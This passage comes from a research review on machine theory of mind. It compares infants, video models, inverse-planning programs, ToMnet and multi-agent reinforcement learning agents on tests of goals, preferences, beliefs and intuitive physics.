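BIB's expected endings came from earlier infant studies with other materials, so nobody knew at first whether infants would have the same expectations about shapes on a grid. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) showed the videos to 58 infants aged eleven months over Zoom, in 288 sessions, and compared the infants with three networks. Two networks predicted the agent's next movement, one treating the familiarisation frames as an unordered set and the other processing them in order. The third predicted the whole next frame.

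The table below gives the infant results and the networks' accuracy on the full benchmark, which agreed with the networks' behaviour on the infants' videos. The last column shows a later network, the video transformer from Hein and Diepold (2023), *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants really looked equally long at both endings.

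| Task | Infants looked longer at unexpected ending? | Movement network, unordered | Movement network, ordered | Frame network | Video transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Yes (p = 0.049) | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 82.1% |
| Multi-agent | No (p = 0.071) | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Inaccessible goal | No (p = 0.891) | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 89.8% |
| Efficient agent | Yes (p = 0.008) | 96.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
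| Inefficient agent | No (p = 0.119) | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% | 29.5% |
| Instrumental action | No (p = 0.853) | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 92.6% |

The infants reacted as expected in only two of the six tasks. The preference result barely reached the usual threshold of 0.05, although an earlier experiment with fewer infants also found it (p = 0.040). In the multi-agent task, infants tended to look longer at the ending that was meant to be less surprising, perhaps because the new agent appeared only there. Other failures may also be due to the materials. The key, for example, was an unfamiliar tool that the infants had never handled, and in earlier studies infants understood tools when they were familiar with them or had tried them out.

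Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in a new setting. Their evidence is fairly weak. In the infants' version of the task, the same inefficient agent then moved either efficiently or inefficiently, and infants' looking times did not differ reliably between the two. The conclusion relies on this result not differing significantly from the one for efficient agents. With effects this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

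All the networks learned to expect efficient routes, more strongly than the infants did. They had seen thousands of agents take short routes in training, but they still had to apply this to a changed layout instead of predicting the path that the agent had just taken eight times. This is some evidence that they had learned more than particular paths. The networks did much worse on the preference task. The first movement network scored 26.3%, so it usually predicted that the agent would return to the old place. The other two scored at chance because, in about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object.

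The networks could also have succeeded with the key by following the rule "agents go straight to the object", without understanding what the key is for. This would explain why they scored almost 99% or more when there was no green barrier, but between 47% and 63% when they had to recognise whether a barrier blocked the goal.

To compare networks with infants overall, Stojnić and colleagues put both on a common scale and measured the distance between their average reactions to the unexpected endings. The three networks were 0.297 to 0.492 away from the infants, while a hypothetical network that was never surprised was only 0.143 away. That network was closer because the infants' own average reactions were small, typically 0.143 standard deviations. A network that confidently gave the right answer in every task would also have been far from the infants. The distance depends on how weak and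 noisy infants' looking is as well as on what they know, so the pattern of successes on each task is a better guide.

### A transformer that came closer

Hein and Diepold trained their transformer on BIB's background episodes to predict the agent's next position and the next frame. The transformer compares parts of the current scene with parts of the familiarisation trials, which suits a task about recognising the same object in a new place. To save memory, they gave it only the three patches of each frame that had changed most, which nearly always contained the agent. One of its two training targets also marked which shape was the agent. The transformer therefore did not have to discover agents in the pixels by itself.

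Hein and Diepold's model scored 82.1% on the preference task, which is the best evidence so far that a network trained without text can predict that an agent will follow an object. Part of the model's overall lead depends on how they measured surprise. They used the average error over all frames because it gave better results on most tasks, whereas Gandhi and colleagues had used the maximum because it worked better for their networks. With the maximum, the preference score falls only slightly, to 80.8%, but the instrumental score falls from 92.6% to 84.7%.

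Hein and Diepold then removed patches of the familiarisation trials one at a time to see which mattered. In 52.6% of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames, in which the agent reaches its object. The network also did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with eight. An observer who infers a preference should grow more confident with repetition, so these results suggest that the network follows a simpler rule, "an agent goes to the kind of object reached in the last trial". This rule would also explain the 49.1% in the multi-agent task, since it doesn't depend on which agent made the earlier choice. In 27.9% of cases in that task, the network's predicted frames showed the old agent when a new one was on the screen.

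The key task showed more clearly how quirks of the training data affected the transformer's predictions. In the background episodes, the key always lay next to the agent, so the agent reached it in one step. In the test, the key was mostly far away, but the transformer still gave the key's position as a possible first step in 47% of cases. It also often predicted that the green barrier would vanish near the end of the video even if nobody had used the key, because the barrier was always gone by then in training. The transformer achieved a score of 92.6% even though it had learned when barriers disappear but not what removes them.

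Linear probes could recover the positions of the agent, the object, the key and the lock from the network's activity, and were generally more accurate in deeper layers. Hein and Diepold take this to mean that the network implicitly tracks agents, goals and subgoals. But decoding an object's position doesn't show that the network represents it as the agent's goal. To show that, a probe would have to identify the preferred object when two are present, before the agent starts moving.

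### Inverse planning

A program that starts with the idea of a goal can solve nearly all of BIB. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used inverse planning. Planning works out which actions would achieve a given goal. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

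$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \propto P(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid s_{k-1}, g)$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before the agent moves, and $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability that an agent with that goal takes action $a$ in state $s$. This probability depends on how costly the action makes the trip:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

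$Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the total cost of reaching $g$ if the agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$. The parameter $\beta$ is the agent's efficiency. At $\beta = 0$ the agent moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it takes the lowest-cost path more often.

Suppose the program initially assigns equal probability to the ball and the cone. Its prior for preferences is the simplest one, equivalent to having seen each object chosen once. After eight trips to the ball, the probability that the agent will choose the ball again in the swap trial is $(8+1)/(8+2) = 0.9$. The agent then sets off towards the cone. Suppose it can only step left or right, and a step the wrong way makes the trip two steps longer. With $\beta = 1$, each step towards the cone multiplies the odds for the cone by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds start at 9 to 1 for the ball, and after two steps they are about 6 to 1 for the cone.

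The program measures surprise partly by how far this probability moves from where it started. If the agent reaches the cone, the probability of the cone rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, a change of about 0.9. If the agent goes to the ball, the change is only 0.1. In the multi-agent task, a new agent has no history, so both objects start at 0.5 and its trip to the cone produces a change of about 0.5. The program also measures surprise about efficiency, using changes in its estimate of $\beta$, and has a third measure for movements that no goal explains well.

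The program was right on 99.7% of pairs in the preference task, 99.2% in the multi-agent task and at least 95% in the others. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it almost everything that a network would have to learn. It received the positions and identities of agents and objects instead of video frames. They mention a variant that first extracted these from 3D scenes and did about as well. They also supplied the rules of the grid, including what keys do, and the assumptions that agents have preferences and vary in efficiency. One step removes unreachable objects from the list of possible goals, which is what the inaccessible-goal task tests. They fitted only the weights that turn surprise into a plausibility score, using artificial examples.

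The result shows that goals, preferences and costs are sufficient to solve the whole benchmark, so ambiguous videos cannot explain the networks' failures. It is not evidence that such concepts arise from data. A stricter test would check whether a network's expectations strengthen with each familiarisation trial, as the program's do, rising from 0.67 after one trip to 0.9 after eight. A network that infers preferences should show a similar rise.

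### Physical events and the 2026 criticism

General-purpose video models have done better on surprise tests about objects. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of clips, one of which showed an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA's measured surprise was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. The figure was 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. Untrained copies were near chance, while a copy trained on only 128 hours of video scored over 70% on IntPhys.

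The scores depended strongly on the kind of event. V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but it was close to chance on collisions and on solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects were too rare in the training videos, or that a network may need to act on objects to learn about them. Versions of V-JEPA 2 trained for *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) were similarly uneven, with the larger ones scoring 88% to 97% on IntPhys but only 57% to 60% on InfLevel. Because nearly all social events are interactions, these weaknesses matter more for learning social concepts than the 98% score does.

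All these scores rest on the assumption, stated explicitly in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), that plausible videos should surprise a model less if its predictions capture real physics. But a video can be hard to predict for other reasons. When an object teleports, for instance, the pixels move in a way that is rare in natural video. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, therefore flipped and reversed the test videos, which leaves such motion statistics intact. A mirror image of a falling ball is still physically possible, while a falling ball shown upside down is not. On GRASP, V-JEPA was correctly surprised by upside-down and reversed clips but not by mirrored ones. On IntPhys, where it had scored 98%, only the mirrored clips surprised it. The work is a conference poster and doesn't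 explain why a mirror image should be surprising, but it gives good reason to doubt that the 98% reflects knowledge of physics.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the error rises at the place and time of the violation. They compared the usual measure, the average error over the whole scene, with the error in the patches where the possible and impossible videos differ. For a small V-JEPA model trained on recordings from children's head-mounted cameras, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the whole-scene score was right although the error at the violation was higher for the possible video. This is weak evidence against V-JEPA in general, because the model was at an early stage of training and was right on only 44% of pairs by the usual measure. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs. Localised scores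 are a useful check on a surprise test, but they don't always lower the result. Among the larger models, V-JEPA's accuracy on one type of violation rose from about 68% to 73% when Xu and Cai looked only at the relevant patches.

A surprise test can also miss information that a network has. VideoMAE models learn by filling in missing pixels, and Garrido and colleagues found that one performed barely better than an untrained network. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained a readout on the frozen features of such a model and reached 73.9% on IntPhys2, a harder successor to IntPhys. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but features can evidently separate possible from impossible events even if raw prediction error doesn't.

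No published study appears to have tested V-JEPA or another current general-purpose video model on BIB, AGENT or a similar test of agents' goals. One obstacle is that BIB episodes last up to two minutes, while V-JEPA models process about three or four seconds at a time. Hein and Diepold found that one familiarisation trial worked as well as eight, so a sped-up pair of trips might fit into a single clip. BIB's design would also avoid part of the criticism of the physics tests, because both of its endings show ordinary movement and the unexpected one looks more familiar.

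### Helpers, hinderers and the human standard

BIB contains no helping, hindering or harm. The hill scene is the obvious infant study to adapt, but its large replication, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, did not find the original preference for the helper. The replication is hard to dismiss as hostile, because Kiley Hamlin, the first author of the original study, took part in the project, known as ManyBabies4. The journal also accepted the plan before the project began, so the decision to publish did not depend on the result.

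The laboratories repeated a video version of the experiment, with which Hamlin had herself reported the preference in 2015. This weakens the objection that the 2007 infants had watched live puppets instead. The video version is also the relevant one for comparisons with networks, since a network would see only the video. The other main defence of the original finding is that the preference may appear at a later age or need a more sensitive measure, as the later study of eleven-month-olds suggests. But that study used a different scene, so the hill scene still can't serve as a test with a known right answer.

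Even a solid preference in infants would be difficult to turn into a surprise test, because infants in the hill studies chose a character and a video model doesn't make choices. Researchers could instead show the climber later approaching either the helper or the hinderer and compare the model's prediction errors. A model that predicted the climber would approach the helper would be predicting the climber's preference, and preference is a social concept. It could do this without representing the helper's act as good for the climber.

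Infants therefore provide a weak standard for evaluative concepts and a narrow one for social concepts. Eleven-month-olds' responses support BIB's preference and efficiency tasks, so a network that fails the preference task lacks something that infants probably have. On the other four tasks, a low score shows only that the network differs from what the designers expected. Adults would provide a firmer standard, because they recognised an agent's goal in the PHASE animations 97% of the time. But adults have had years of language, so their success can't show that the tasks are solvable without it. Showing that was the main reason to test infants.

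## Networks that learn to predict other agents, in simulation, robotics and driving

None of BIB's tasks includes an agent that is mistaken about where something is. Tests of belief come from other research, in which a network observes many agents and learns to predict what each will do. These networks learn agents' preferences from behaviour alone, and can predict some mistakes that agents make because they missed an event. It is less clear that the networks represent beliefs, and several newer systems contain beliefs or intentions only because their designers built them in.

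### The observer in Machine Theory of Mind

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an observer network called ToMnet. It receives the movements of simulated agents in a grid of 11 by 11 squares with walls and coloured objects. The agents differ in what they prefer and how they move, and ToMnet has to predict the behaviour of agents that were absent from its training. It works in three steps:

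1. A "character net" turns each of the agent's past episodes $\tau_j$ into a vector and adds the vectors up, $e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j)$.
2. A "mental state net" combines this sum with the agent's path so far in the current episode, $e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{char}})$.
3. A "prediction net" takes both vectors and the current grid. It outputs the probability of each next action, the object the agent will end up taking, and the squares it will visit.

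Training adjusted all three parts of ToMnet together to make its predictions match what the agents did. In most of the experiments, ToMnet received no labels for goals or beliefs. It received the complete state of the grid, so it never had to find agents or objects in pixels.

The simplest agents had no goals at all. Each chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities, and ToMnet learned to predict them about as well as anyone could. The best prediction here is only a matter of counting. If an agent has moved left $k$ times in $n$ moves, the probability that it will move left next is

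$$\frac{\alpha + k}{5\alpha + n}$$

where $\alpha$ describes the population the agent comes from. When $\alpha$ is 0.01, most agents repeat one action almost all the time, and a single move to the left raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.96. When $\alpha$ is 3, agents vary their moves and the same observation raises it only to 0.25. An observer can therefore predict these agents as well as possible without representing any mental state, because they have none.

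Other agents planned the best route to the object that gave them the most reward. After ToMnet processed one past episode, its predictions of the agent's route and final object broadly matched the agent's behaviour. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character vector to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar vectors, even if ToMnet had been trained only to predict the next action. The preference could therefore be decoded from the vector, although it was never labelled in training.

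Another experiment penalised movement heavily for a fifth of the agents, so they mostly took the nearest object. If an agent had passed nearby objects to reach a distant one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere in the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, since the agent might have preferred that object or just avoided moving further. The rule that may explain the video transformer's success on BIB, "an agent goes to the kind of object reached in the last trial", would give the same prediction in both cases. ToMnet is therefore better evidence than the video transformer that a network can learn agents' preferences from their behaviour, although its input was much easier and the preferences always concerned the same few objects.

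### The false-belief test

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that saw only the 5 by 5 squares around them. The agents were neural networks with a memory, trained by reward, with a side task of estimating where the objects were. Each had to reach a star before taking its favourite object. When it stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would swap places. If an agent had seen the blue object on its way to the star and was now too far away to notice the swap, it headed back to the object's old place.

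ToMnet's input included the whole grid, even swaps that the agent missed. In a scene modelled on the tests used with children, it correctly predicted that an agent would stop going to the old location after a swap within two squares of the agent, and would return there after a more distant swap. Its predictions were less accurate in randomly generated mazes, because it to some extent predicted that agents would react to swaps just outside their view.

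Familiarity with swaps from the training data can't fully explain the original ToMnet's predictions of how agents respond to them, because Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet without any swaps and its predictions followed the same pattern. However, a replication with a related network, ToMnet-N, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) attributes the network's success mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which involved false beliefs.

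A simpler rule could still produce ToMnet's result. Whether an agent saw a swap depended only on how far away it happened, so the rule "agents react only to changes nearby" gives the right answer without referring to sight or belief. A network could learn this rule from ordinary episodes, in which close objects affect an agent's next step more than distant ones do. However, a single fixed distance can't explain the experiment with agents whose fields of view ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 squares. A swap three squares away is visible to an agent with the largest field of view but not to one with the smallest, and ToMnet predicted their different reactions from their past behaviour. This requires something close to a representation of how far each agent can see, but not a representation of where the agent believes the blue object is.

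In a final experiment, ToMnet learned to predict agents' beliefs explicitly from labelled examples. The labels came from an extra output in each agent that gave its belief about where each object was. This output was read from the agent's memory and did not drive its actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that this method assumes access to other agents' internal states, which real observers rarely have.

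### Robots that predict robots

Researchers have since used ToMnet's design in other settings. *ToMCAT* (2025), for example, uses the same three parts to infer what members of a cooperating team are trying to do. Work with physical robots has more often used camera images instead of structured input.

Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, gave an observer network one picture of a scene before a robot started to move. The network had to produce a picture of what the robot would do, and it succeeded 98.5% of the time. It received no symbols or hints about which parts of the scene mattered, which removed one of ToMnet's advantages. But a high score is weak evidence of mental-state concepts if the robot follows a fixed routine, because the network then only needs to learn which path follows from each starting picture.

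A test is more informative when the observer's camera can see a goal that the robot can't. Suppose a box stands between the robot and the nearest target, hiding it from the robot. An observer that only draws a path to the nearest target will be wrong, while one that accounts for the robot's viewpoint will predict that the robot goes elsewhere. If training includes many such scenes, however, the observer can learn that robots don't go to targets with a box in front of them. Showing that it has learned more than this would require testing it with a new kind of obstacle, such as a glass screen that blocks the robot's path but not its view.

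In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (2021), one robot hides from another among obstacles. The hider's network predicts where the seeker will be and what image the seeker will see if the hider takes a given action. Producing that image requires a good deal of spatial reasoning, but the designers built the network to output the seeker's view, so the idea that other agents have a view came from them. The seeker also followed one fixed strategy, and the hider might not cope with a different one.

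V-JEPA 2's robot planner moves an arm to produce a result that a researcher specifies with a picture, such as a cup in a new place. A network that Assran and colleagues trained on robot recordings predicts the outcomes of different sequences of arm movements, and the planner picks the sequence whose predicted outcome has the encoding closest to the picture's. The arm makes the first movement, then the planner repeats the process. This shows that features learned from video can support physical control. Because the researcher supplies the goal and the arm is the only agent involved, success shows nothing about whether the network represents anyone else's goals.

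### What driving policies encode about other cars

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed three networks that use recorded traffic scenes, each nine seconds long. One learned to imitate the recorded drivers, using up to 80,000 scenes. Another learned from rewards in a simulator, using up to 10,000 scenes. The third, SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 cells, each 12.5 metres wide, and tested whether probes could read off which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

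The probes could read very little about where other vehicles would be. On the imitation network, their F1 score, which balances missed positions against false alarms, was below 10% for other vehicles and above 50% for the car's own future position. The score gave rarely occupied cells as much weight as common ones, which makes the low result look somewhat worse than it is, but the gap is still large. Probes on the network with the most training data scored about 6 points higher than the same kind of probe on the raw input when predicting one second ahead, and under 2 points higher at four seconds. The gains were smaller for vehicles that turned than for those that went straight.

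Between 1,000 and 10,000 training scenes, the reward-trained network's rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 6.0% to 2.3%. Over the same range, the probe's advantage over the raw input at four seconds fell from about 7 points to slightly below zero. The network seems to have become safer while keeping less readily decodable information about where other cars were going, so better driving did not require better long-range predictions of others.

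Even a good probe result would have been little evidence that the networks represented other drivers' goals, because a car's speed and lane mostly determine where it will be a second later. Jeon and colleagues also list a "goal position" for each surrounding vehicle among the inputs to the imitation and reward-trained networks. They list no current position for these vehicles, so "goal position" may be an error. If it is correct, the networks were given the other drivers' destinations and did not need to infer them.

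The networks also used other vehicles in ways that had little to do with predicting their movements. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other cars, which should make driving easier, the networks left the road more often. Empty roads were rare in the training data, and the networks had probably learned to use traffic as a cue for something else, such as where the road goes.

To connect prediction errors with planning, Jeon and colleagues examined simulated drives that ended in a collision. In the imitation network, the probe's signal for the area the other vehicle occupied became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the collision. The reward-trained network showed a similar pattern in far fewer collisions. This fits the idea that the car crashed because its internal prediction came too late. However, the analysis covers only drives that ended in collisions, so it doesn't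 show how often an equally late prediction did no harm. Some of these collisions may also have been hard for any driver to foresee.

An intervention addressed the causal question more directly. If $g_o$ is the network's early activity for vehicle $o$, Jeon and colleagues replaced it with

$$g_o' = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_\ell^{s}$$

where $w_\ell^s$ is the probe's direction for "this vehicle will be in cell $\ell$ after $s$ steps", $S$ is the set of time horizons, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They then used a separate probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer. In some cases they moved another vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The decoded plan changed as expected in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the reward-trained one and 40 of 64 for SMART.

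This is some evidence of causal use, which most of the video studies lack. However, Jeon and colleagues scored the plan that a probe decoded and did not check whether the car then drove differently. They also show a few edits with random positions but give no success rate for them, so it is unclear how often any edit of that size would have changed the plan. At most, the result supports the claim that the networks use an expectation of where other vehicles will be. This is not enough to show a social concept, because a network could use the same kind of expectation for a falling rock.

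### Beliefs and intentions that designers supply

Some researchers build networks with dedicated parts for representing mental states, rather than relying on training to produce these concepts. These networks are easier to inspect, but people supply most of the concepts in them.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and believes some places to be closed, although all are really open. The network receives ten of a pedestrian's earlier walks, five recent ones and the current path. It estimates the preferences $\hat\pi$ and the beliefs $\hat b$, and then predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path $z$ alone:

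$$\hat p(\text{destination}) = F(\hat\pi,\, \hat b,\, z)$$

During training, the simulator supplied the correct preferences, beliefs and destinations. The network therefore learned to infer these from movement, but it did not learn that preferences and beliefs exist.

Because the estimates are explicit, Doering and colleagues could edit one and see how the prediction changed. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone who wanted a different kind of place raised the predicted probability of going to that kind of place by 13 to 34 percentage points, depending on how they built the replacement. Marking the pedestrian's destination as "believed closed" lowered its probability by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for pedestrians who were new to the network. Pedestrians in the simulator never walk to a place they believe is closed, so a network that used the belief properly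 would have cut the probability to zero.

The belief variable also added almost nothing to prediction. Without it, the network's accuracy at predicting destinations stayed within one percentage point of the full version's, while a version without preferences did much worse. One reason is that the agent believed at most five of the 24 places were closed in any walk, and the network identified these poorly. Performance improved when Doering and colleagues made false beliefs more common. But the comparison shows that a network can have a component called "belief", trained on correct labels, and still predict behaviour almost entirely from habit and direction of travel.

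In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They grouped training partners by how well the partners played with one another, and trained one specialist policy for each group. During a game with an unfamiliar partner, the system predicts the partner's intentions, finds the group whose predictions fit best, and switches to that group's specialist. In the version of the game where players see everything, it did at least as well as a single all-purpose policy in six of seven kitchens. Adapting to the partner therefore helps, and it reduces co-adaptation.

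The intentions came from a list of 44, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and the game supplied the labels. Each intention only describes the partner's next use of the "interact" button. When Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, average scores were only slightly lower. Most of the benefit apparently comes from recognising the partner's style of play, and predicting button presses is nearly enough to do that.

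Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned belief prediction into a reward. In their game, green agents try to stay near a target landmark without revealing to a red adversary which of two landmarks it is. Every agent has an explicit belief about the target, which it learns from the correct answer, and a prediction of what each other agent believes. Its reward is

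$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{error}\big(\hat b_i, b_i\big)$$

where $b_i$ is agent $i$'s actual belief, $\hat b_i$ is the prediction of it, $K$ is the number of agents and $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction counts. An agent can gain by predicting better, or by steering towards situations in which the others' beliefs are easy to predict.

When the green agents received this extra reward, their average score rose from 2.21 to 2.76, and they sometimes swapped landmarks, which may have misled the adversary. When the adversary received it, its score improved from −15.17 to −14.01. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary, since they come from five training runs in one simple game. The network starts from the agent's own belief and learns a correction for each other agent, so the comparison between its own belief and another's is built into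 the design.

| System | What the designers supplied | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| ToMnet, without belief labels | The full grid, and the agents' actual behaviour as targets | Preferences, and roughly how far each agent sees |
| Doering and colleagues | A list of places, and correct preferences, beliefs and destinations | How to estimate these from paths |
| Ni and colleagues | 44 intentions with labels | Which intention a partner is likely to act on, and which specialist suits the partner |
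| Oguntola and colleagues | The possible beliefs, their correct values and access to other agents' beliefs during training | How to predict those beliefs, and how to act so that they become easier to predict |

Only ToMnet shows a network learning a social concept from behaviour without labels for that concept. The other three could be more useful in practice. Oguntola and colleagues defend their approach partly by arguing that an agent trained on a task may find a shortcut that looks like theory of mind. Supplying the concept avoids that uncertainty, but doesn't show whether the network would have learned it unaided.

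### Separating beliefs from behaviour rules

Accurate prediction doesn't strictly require mental-state concepts. An agent's beliefs depend on what it has seen, so a network that receives the agent's whole history can learn to predict actions directly from history and goal. Representing beliefs as an intermediate step reduces how much the network has to learn. Suppose there are 10 possible goals and 20 possible histories, each of which leaves the agent believing that a ball is in either the left or the right box. A network that doesn't represent beliefs has to learn the action for each of 200 combinations of history and goal. A network that represents beliefs has to learn which belief follows from each of the 20 histories and which action follows from each of the 20 combinations of belief and goal, or 40 facts in total. The two networks can be equally accurate on combinations that appeared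 in training, but they differ on combinations that didn't.

The standard false-belief test uses only one of these combinations. In the table below, an agent has seen a ball in the left box, and the ball then moves to the right one. The columns show which box an observer would expect the agent to go to if the observer followed either of two behaviour rules or represented the agent's belief.

| What happens | "Agents react only to changes nearby" | "Agents return to where they last saw the ball" | Belief combined with goal |
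|---|---|---|---|
| The ball moves far away, out of sight | Left | Left | Left |
| The ball moves nearby, behind a screen | Right | Left | Left |
| The ball moves out of sight, and the agent wants to avoid it | Left | Left | Right |
| The ball moves out of sight, and the agent then finds the left box empty | Left | Left | Right |

ToMnet's test corresponds to the top row, where all three give the same answer. The screen separates distance from sight, and the last two rows separate sight from belief. These scenes only work as tests if the observer has seen agents that avoid the ball and agents that fail to see a move, but never an agent that does both. Otherwise it can learn the answer as one more rule. The version of ToMnet trained without swaps is a step in this direction, but the published experiments did not include agents that avoid an object or work out its location by elimination.

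Researchers could use the same scenes to test the network's internals. They would fit a probe for "believes the ball is on the left" on agents that want the ball, then shift the observer's activity in that direction while it predicts an agent that avoids the ball. If the direction represents a belief, the same edit should make the observer expect agents that want the ball to go left and agents that avoid it to go right. If it represents only a tendency to return to the left box, the observer will expect both to go left.

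## Decoding goals and viewpoints from agents trained together

Researchers trained ToMnet and similar observers to predict other agents, so representing an agent's goal helped directly with the training task. Agents trained by reward need only act well, so if another agent's goal or viewpoint can be decoded from their internal activity, it either helped them earn reward or arose by accident. Researchers have used probes on such agents to decode where a partner will end up, whether a rival is facing some food, and how fast a partner works. Most of these results have a simpler explanation than a represented goal or viewpoint, and none of the studies edited the representation to test whether the agent relies on it.

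### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test. Three agents move around a flat space with three landmarks and share the reward

$$r = -\sum_i \min_j d_{ij} - c$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between landmark $i$ and agent $j$, and $c$ is the number of collisions. (The paper prints the formula without the first minus sign, which would reward agents for staying away from the landmarks.) The reward is highest when every landmark has an agent on it, so the agents have to divide the landmarks among themselves.

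Each agent's network received 14 numbers: its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues recorded another 4,000. At each of the 25 time steps, they fitted a linear probe to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode.

Probes on the first hidden layer correctly predicted the partner's destination 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the second hidden layer and on the 14 input numbers were less accurate, and probes on the agent's actions were no better than guessing. The network had therefore made the partner's destination more explicit than it was in the input. Accuracy rose during the episode but was above chance from the first step.

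This is weaker evidence that the network represents goals than it may seem. The network had no memory and its input left out the partners' velocities, so it couldn't tell which way they were moving. The best clue to a partner's destination was probably the nearest landmark. A linear probe can't easily find the nearest landmark from raw coordinates, because landmarks one metre to the partner's left and right are equally near, but a weighted sum counts their positions in opposite directions. A hidden layer can turn coordinates into something closer to distances, and even an untrained layer of 128 units might do this to some extent. Matiisen and colleagues do not report a probe on an untrained network. Their result is therefore consistent with the rule that agents end up at the landmark they are closest to, which doesn't require representing a goal.

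### Co-adaptation and unfamiliar partners

Matiisen and colleagues also paired a trained agent with two simple partners that each always went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving the third free. The table shows one training run. The first figure in each cell is how often the agent covered that landmark when its own team succeeded. The second is how often the new group covered all three landmarks when only that one was free.

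| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

The original team succeeded in 48% of episodes. With fixed partners, an agent did better than that if its favourite landmark was free, but success fell to between 2% and 5% if the free landmark was one it had almost never covered. The other four training runs showed a similar pattern.

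This is co-adaptation, because the other agents had learned to leave landmark 3 alone, so agent 3 could go there whatever else they did. A fixed division of landmarks solves the task without any agent having to infer another's intentions. When an unfamiliar agent took landmark 3, agent 3 still seldom went to the free landmark, even though its input included that agent's position.

Co-adaptation also makes probes look better than they should. For agent 3, a probe that always predicted "landmark 3" would be right in 99% of the team's successful episodes. Matiisen and colleagues therefore took their probe results from agents trained with the order of the agents shuffled at the start of each episode. In ordinary training, the numbers describing a given partner always occupy the same place in the input, so an agent can learn that the partner listed first takes landmark 1. With shuffling, the agent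 has to rely on where its partners are instead.

Shuffled agents succeeded about as often with the fixed partners as with their training partners. Two other remedies worked less well. Giving all three agents the same network helped with fixed partners but made the team much worse. Training several networks for each position helped the team but didn't improve its results with fixed partners.

The 50% to 70% figure for decoding destinations comes from the agents that coped with unfamiliar partners, not the ones that failed with them. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that agents represent their partners' goals and then ignore them. There is also no evidence that the agents coped because of the information the probe found.

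### A rival that can or cannot see the food

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) studies viewpoints rather than goals, using a task modeled on an experiment with chimpanzees. In that experiment, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee sat in cages facing each other with food in between. A dominant chimpanzee nearly always gets food that both can reach. But the subordinate got more food when one piece was out of the dominant's sight, so it seemed to take into account what the dominant could see.

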